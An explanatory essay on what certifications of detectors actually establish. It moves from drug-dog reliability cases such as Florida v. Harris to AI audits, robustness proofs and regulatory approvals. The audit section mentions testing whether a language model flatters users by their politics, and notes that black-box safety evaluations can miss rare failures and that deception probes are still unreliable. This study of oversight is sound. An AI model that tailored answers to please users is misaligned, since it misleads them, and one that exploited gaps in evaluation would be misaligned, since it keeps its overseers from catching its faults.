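Harris asked the trial court to exclude the evidence from the first search. His lawyer pointed to the two searches that had found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, and to Aldo's certificate, which a private company, Drug Beat, had issued in 2004 for one year. It had expired the year before the first stop, and it can't have covered Aldo and Wheetley as a team, because they began working together in 2005. Florida law didn't require a certificate, and the state relied mainly on Aldo's training, which Harris's lawyer didn't question. Aldo had completed a 120-hour course with another handler and a 40-hour refresher with Wheetley,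 who also gave him four hours of exercises a week. According to the training logs, he always found the hidden drugs.

Wheetley kept field records only of alerts that led to arrests. Florida's Supreme Court held in 2011 that an officer without full records could never have good enough reason to rely on his dog. The court required prosecutors to produce the dog's training and certification records, an explanation of what they meant, evidence of the handler's experience, and field records that included alerts after which officers found nothing. The court thought field records could expose a handler who cued the dog, or a dog that couldn't tell residual odor from drugs.

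The US Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). In her opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Elena Kagan objected to the fixed list because probable cause depends on all the circumstances. She wondered how a new dog could satisfy the list. She also thought the Florida judges had overrated field records. If a dog misses drugs in a car, officers usually don't search the car, so nobody discovers the miss. If the dog alerts and officers find nothing, the drugs may be well hidden or the dog may have smelled residual odor. The designers of a controlled test know where the drugs are, so they can count both kinds of error.

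Kagan concluded that if a "bona fide organization" has certified a dog after a controlled test, a court can presume that the dog's alert provides probable cause, unless other evidence conflicts. Recent success in a training program that tested the dog can support the same presumption, which is how the state won even though Aldo's certificate had expired. Florida's Supreme Court then withdrew its earlier opinion, according to Justia's *Harris v. State*.

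### Whether controlled tests are the better measure

Kagan was right that field records can't provide a detection rate. But the legal question was how likely officers were to find drugs or other evidence in this truck, and test results can't establish that without the prevalence, which Kagan didn't discuss. Her presumption is more reasonable where officers use dogs only on cars they already suspect, but then part of the probability comes from their suspicion.

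Residual odor widens the gap between the test and the legal question. Kagan reasoned that a dog recognizes an odor, so it makes no mistake by alerting to one that drugs have left behind. That is a fair way to score the dog. But suppose 100 cars smell of drugs and 40 still contain some. A dog with a perfect nose would alert to all 100, and officers would find drugs in 40. The dog would get a perfect score on a certification test, so the 40% rate would appear only in field records. Kagan thought an alert usually still makes it fairly probable that officers will find drugs or evidence of a drug crime, but she gave no figure for how often they do.

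She also argued that police have strong reasons to train accurate dogs, since a bad one wastes their time and exposes them to unnecessary risk. This is only partly convincing, because a false alert also lets officers search a car they otherwise couldn't, and the driver bears most of the burden of a fruitless search.

Even the controlled evidence about Aldo had a weakness, because Wheetley hid the drugs for the weekly exercises himself and could have cued Aldo without noticing. Harris's lawyers raised blind testing in the Supreme Court, but Kagan declined to consider it because they hadn't raised it at trial.

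The two alerts were still poor evidence that Aldo was unreliable. Both came at the same door handle of a truck whose driver cooked and used methamphetamine, so they may well have had the same cause, and the first search did uncover a drug crime. The outcome is easier to defend than the general preference for controlled tests.

### Challenging a certificate in court

Kagan left defendants several ways to challenge an alert. They can argue that a certifier's standards are too lax or its methods faulty, and examine how the dog and handler did in the test. They can also show that the officer cued the dog or that the team worked in unfamiliar conditions. Kagan accepted that even field history may sometimes be relevant. A defense lawyer could therefore ask how many blanks the test contained, who knew where the drugs were, and how many attempts the team needed.

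Kagan didn't explain what makes an organization "bona fide." The UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* raises the question of how extensive and realistic the organization's tests would have to be. It also quotes law professor Orin Kerr's remark that the Court denied there was any particular test for probable cause and then created one.

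In 2019 a federal magistrate judge in Iowa decided that a defendant had overcome the presumption that Duke, a drug dog with one month on the job, was reliable. According to an extract in *Def overcomes presumption of reliability of new drug dog*, the judge had too little information about Duke's certifier, MK9, to conclude that it was a bona fide organization. A South Carolina judge had taken the same approach a year earlier. Both judges ruled that the prosecutors had not shown the certifier to be a good one, without finding that it was bad.

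A lawyer who wants to examine a dog's past performance needs records of it. The Global Forensic and Justice Center recommends filming some training sessions so that the trainer and handler can review them, but it advises against archiving the videos. An agency that follows this advice discards some of the best evidence of whether its handlers cue their dogs.

Video initially helped the defendant in an Idaho case about a drug dog named Edo. Shawna Pendleton's lawyer had collected footage that allegedly showed Edo sniffing a car door briefly and then turning to his handler for confirmation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho Supreme Court rules the state must give drug dog records* (2023). After watching the video of Pendleton's own stop, the trial judge said it wasn't obvious that the dog was working. The Idaho Supreme Court upheld an order for four months of Edo's field records,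 including video of every sniff. According to that court's summary of *State of Idaho v. Shawna Rae Pendleton* (2026), the trial judge later excluded the evidence against Pendleton, but Idaho's Court of Appeals reversed that decision, finding that the footage and the officer's testimony established probable cause. The Supreme Court then agreed to review the case and scheduled a hearing for May 8, 2026.

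### Dogs with poor field records

Other courts have accepted alerts from dogs whose field records were known and unimpressive. In 2010 a dog named Lex alerted to Larry Bentley's car in Illinois, and officers found almost 15 kilograms of cocaine. Lex alerted to 93% of the cars he sniffed, and officers found drugs after 59.5% of his alerts. His handler rewarded him for every alert in the field, correct or not. In *United States of America v. Larry Bentley*, Chief Judge Diane Wood (2015) called this "a terrible way to promote accurate detection." She upheld the search anyway, because the trial judge had properly weighed Lex's training and 59.5% was high enough. Other federal appeals courts had accepted rates of 57% and 43%. Wood warned against a "race to the bottom" and said poor training could lead courts to exclude evidence.

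The 59.5% find rate is very weak evidence of Lex's ability to detect drugs. Of every 100 cars he sniffed, he alerted to 93, and officers found drugs in about 55 of those. Even if none of the other seven contained drugs, 55% of the cars officers chose for him did. His alert therefore raised the chance of finding drugs from 55% to 59.5% at most, and if several of the seven contained drugs, it didn't raise the chance at all. The head of the institute that trained Lex said the dog alerted so often because police called for him only when they were already suspicious. If so, the officers deserve most of the credit for the finds. A court should compare a dog's find rate with the rate for all the cars it sniffs, instead of asking only whether the find rate is high enough.

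Bentley might have lost even without the alert. He had contradicted himself about where his girlfriend lived, there was a spare tire on the back seat, and he was carrying far more cash than he had admitted. Wood suggested that the government had conceded too quickly that these facts didn't amount to probable cause.

Idaho's Supreme Court went further in January 2026, in *State of Idaho v. Joshua J. Barritt* (Brody, 2026). A dog named Payk had alerted to seven cars in 15 days, including Barritt's, and officers had found drugs or related evidence in three (43%). Payk's certificate was current, and his handler testified that certification required Payk to find every target with no false alerts. The court upheld the search of Barritt's car because he had challenged only Payk's field record, and not the dog's certification, training or handling.

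Seven alerts are too few to show much, since the 95% confidence interval around 43% runs from about 10% to 82%. The 43% also includes the search of Barritt's own car, and courts don't judge probable cause by what a search later finds. Before that search, the record was two finds in six alerts. The "100%" from the controlled tests needs the same caution, and Brody didn't say how many trials it came from. If there were ten, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence only that the detection rate is above 74%.

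Payk's handler had an explanation for each of the four empty cars. He had smelled marijuana in one himself, which is reasonably good evidence. For another, he knew only that the occupants had a long drug history, which doesn't show that the car smelled of drugs that day. He said he didn't count any such alert as a bad one. If the court accepts this kind of explanation every time, no field record could count against a dog.

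Officers can supply some of the information a certificate leaves out. In the Florida decision about dogs that can't distinguish illegal cannabis from hemp, Judge Pratt suggested that officers ask drivers questions that would rule out lawful cannabis. He thought the answers and the alert together could provide probable cause (Jax Today, 2025).

### Whether examiners need to look inside

Courts have to judge a dog by its behavior because nobody can read its brain. An examiner can also look inside a neural network, though researchers disagree about how much this helps.

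Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that being able to run a model at will is sufficient for deciding whether to trust it. This is called black-box access, because the examiner sees only inputs and outputs. The user first defines a "contract," which states the task and the kind of data that the model must handle. The examiner then collects "behavior certificates," each of which pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion. Good results on images from hospital A, for instance, support the conclusion that the model will do well on more images from hospital A. Shen criticizes the developers of early medical models for drawing the same conclusion about hospital B. The degree of trust is the probability that the model will fulfill the contract, given all the certificates:

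P(success on the contract | behavior certificates)

Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and Shen sees no reason to treat AI differently. In Shen's view, looking inside a model is most useful for finding faults. If a network recognizes chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, an examiner can predict that the network will fail when there is no spoon. But an explanation can be wrong, so the examiner has to decide whether to trust the explanation as well as the model. Shen also cites experiments in which people trusted a transparent model too much, even though it performed worse than an opaque one.

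Shen's conclusion follows almost directly from the definitions. If trust concerns only behavior on specified cases, someone who can run the model on those cases has what they need to decide whether to trust it. In practice, an examiner can run only some of the cases, and input-output tests cannot rule out a failure on an untested input. Shen concedes that testing can take enormous effort, and that looking inside the model can help when data are scarce or the user can't yet say exactly what the model should do.

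*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that examiners should also have white-box and "outside-the-box" access. With white-box access, an examiner can inspect the weights and activations and retrain the model. The examiner can also find failures much faster than by guessing, by calculating which small change to an input would most affect the output. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

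Casper and colleagues give the example of an examiner who wants to know whether a language model tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. Black-box tests can only collect answers that seem unbiased. Showing that no classifier can tell from the model's activations which kind of user it is talking to would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to their politics, but the examiner can try only some classifiers, and a better one might succeed. A classifier's success would also be hard to interpret, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. Casper and colleagues accept that these methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet managed a thorough analysis of a large model.

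The case for outside-the-box access is stronger. An examiner who knew that all the COVID-19 X-rays in a training set came from one collection, and all the others from a different one, would suspect a shortcut and know which images to test. The developer can easily provide that information. The training logs that Florida's Supreme Court wanted for drug dogs serve a similar purpose.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. A hospital with 10,000 correctly labeled X-rays of its own can measure a detector's error rate on such images without access to the detector's weights. It can't do this for a new scanner if it has no images from it, but inspecting the detector's internals might reveal that it relies on something the new scanner will change. The examiner would still have to run the detector to confirm this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a similar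 middle position. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results come from the system itself, and considers when an auditor needs more.

More recent work has mostly supported deeper access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a black-box test can show that a safeguard fails without showing why or how to fix it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves mathematically that black-box estimates can be badly wrong when situations that matter in use are very rare in the test, and that probing a model's internals can overcome this. To benefit from that result in practice, an examiner would need a probe that reliably detects the right thing, and the deception probes tested so far don't do that.

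*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside examiners often have only black-box access to the most advanced models, and that even this depends on the developer's consent. Developers have a legitimate worry about granting more, since *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that activations and other internal data could help someone reconstruct a model. Examiners could reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises or running their analyses on its servers. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts.

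### Equal scores, different behavior

Two detectors can have the same test score and still behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers on the same data with the same method. The classifiers differed only in their random seed, which sets details such as starting weights. On ordinary test images, they averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary images was almost useless for predicting its score on the pixelated ones.

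Other changes separated the networks much less. On images with altered brightness, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points. So an examiner can't assume that equally good networks will diverge under every new condition, and has to test the conditions that matter. Even on the ordinary images, two of these networks typically gave different answers for 16% of them, although they got nearly the same number right.

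The researchers found a similar problem in a medical detector. They trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting point of the final stage of training. They then tested the versions on 287 photographs from a type of camera that wasn't in the training data. The AUC varied more between versions on these photographs than on the standard test set of 3,712 images, and the smaller sample probably doesn't fully explain the difference (*p* = 0.007).

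A clinic with the new camera could therefore get a better or worse detector by luck, and the developer's usual test wouldn't reveal which. A certificate for one version shouldn't carry over to a retrained one, even one with the same training data and test score. Both sides of the dispute over access can use these results. They show that a standard test set isn't enough, but D'Amour and colleagues found the differences by running the networks on new images, without looking inside.

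### Mathematical proofs of robustness

Engineers also use the word "certified" for a mathematical proof that a network's output won't change if its input changes slightly. Such a proof covers every input within a certain distance of the original, including those nobody has tried.

The idea is easiest to see in a linear probe. Suppose it has two weights, 3 and 4. If the activations move a distance *r* in any direction, the score changes by at most

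√(3² + 4²) × r = 5r

An input that scores 2 points above the threshold will still produce an alert if its activations move by less than 2/5, or 0.4.

Large networks are harder to analyze. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published a method called randomized smoothing. The detector classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and gives the most common answer. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and a share *p* of all possible noisy copies (more than half) would get that answer, the answer can't change within a distance of

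R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. Engineers have to estimate *p* from a sample of copies, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level.

This distance, 0.64, is small for an image. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, which here run from 0 to 1. If they all change equally, each can change by only 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, which is less than half the smallest step in an ordinary image file. A student who turns a bag of chips slightly toward the camera changes the image far more.

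The proof also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes Taki Allen's bag for a gun, a robustness proof would show that it makes the same mistake on every almost identical picture. So researchers usually report the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying the same way.

### What official approvals cover

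Legislators choose the criteria for official approvals, and a detector's error rate is rarely the main one. ZeroEyes advertises that its gun detector has a SAFETY Act designation, which the Department of Homeland Security awards and which limits the seller's liability. Officials consider whether the product has proved useful and effective, but also how large the seller's liability could be and whether the seller would keep the product off the market without protection. The Act sets no minimum detection rate. The designation is separate from the Act's certification, for which officials must find that the product performs as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe.

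The FDA clears many medical detectors because they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. Its regulations forbid manufacturers from suggesting that such clearance amounts to official approval. For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, the FDA also requires evidence that people read the images better with the software's help. That comes closer to testing a team than most approvals do, although the clearance covers the device and not any hospital's staff.

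The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment for AI systems it classes as high-risk. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out this assessment itself, checking that it has managed risks, kept technical records and made human oversight possible. The provider must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't give a number. These duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

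Some American state laws set requirements for the developer rather than the detector. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report how far outside evaluators were involved. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its plan even if the company used a deception probe that mistakes role-play for lying.

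| Certificate or approval | What it establishes | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Dog certificate | A dog and handler passed a stated test | Team |
| Robustness proof | The output stays the same close to a given input | Detector |
| SAFETY Act designation | The product qualifies for limits on liability | Detector and its seller |
| FDA clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to an earlier one for a stated use | Detector, sometimes with evidence about its readers |
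| EU conformity assessment | The system and the provider's procedures meet the Act's requirements | Detector and developer |
| California's frontier AI law | The developer has published its safety plan and reports | Developer |

### A precise certificate

If a certificate read "This gun detector is certified 95% accurate," a principal couldn't tell from it what the 95% measures, whether people reviewed the alerts, or whether the result applies to the version now running at the school. The table shows what a precise certificate for the same product might contain.

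| Entry | Wording |
|---|---|
| Detector | Version 4.2, with the alert threshold at 0.80 |
| Team | The vendor's 24 reviewers, who see only images that produce an alert, with the suspected gun highlighted |
| Target | A handgun or rifle, or a replica with the same outline, held in plain view 3 to 15 meters from an indoor camera |
| Test cases | 300 staged clips with a target and 600 with a phone, tool or musical instrument, from ten schools that supplied no training data; each clip staged separately |
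| Blinding | The examiner mixed the clips into ordinary footage over three months. Neither the reviewers nor the vendor knew when they would appear |
| Targets called | 285 of 300 (95%). With 95% confidence, the rate for such clips at these schools is above 92%. The lowest result at one school was 26 of 30 |
| Other objects called | 6 of 600 (1%). With 95% confidence, the rate is below 2% |
| Ordinary footage | 2 false calls in 4,000 camera-days |
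| Test for shortcuts | In 100 pairs of clips that differed only in whether the actor held a replica gun or a phone, the detector alerted to the gun alone in 91 |
| Date and attempts | Testing ended on June 30, 2026. This was the vendor's second attempt; in the first, the team called 261 of 300 targets |
| Not tested | Guns in bags or out of view, outdoor cameras, the school's response to a call, and the network's inner workings |
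| Void if | The vendor changes the network, the threshold or the reviewers' screen; more than six reviewers leave; the school installs a different type of camera; or 12 months pass |

The principal can now see that the test covered the vendor's reviewers but not the school's own staff, who would have to act on the reviewers' calls. A school district can also use the figure for ordinary footage to estimate its workload. At a rate of two false calls in 4,000 camera-days, a district with 7,000 cameras, like Baltimore County, should expect three or four false calls a day.
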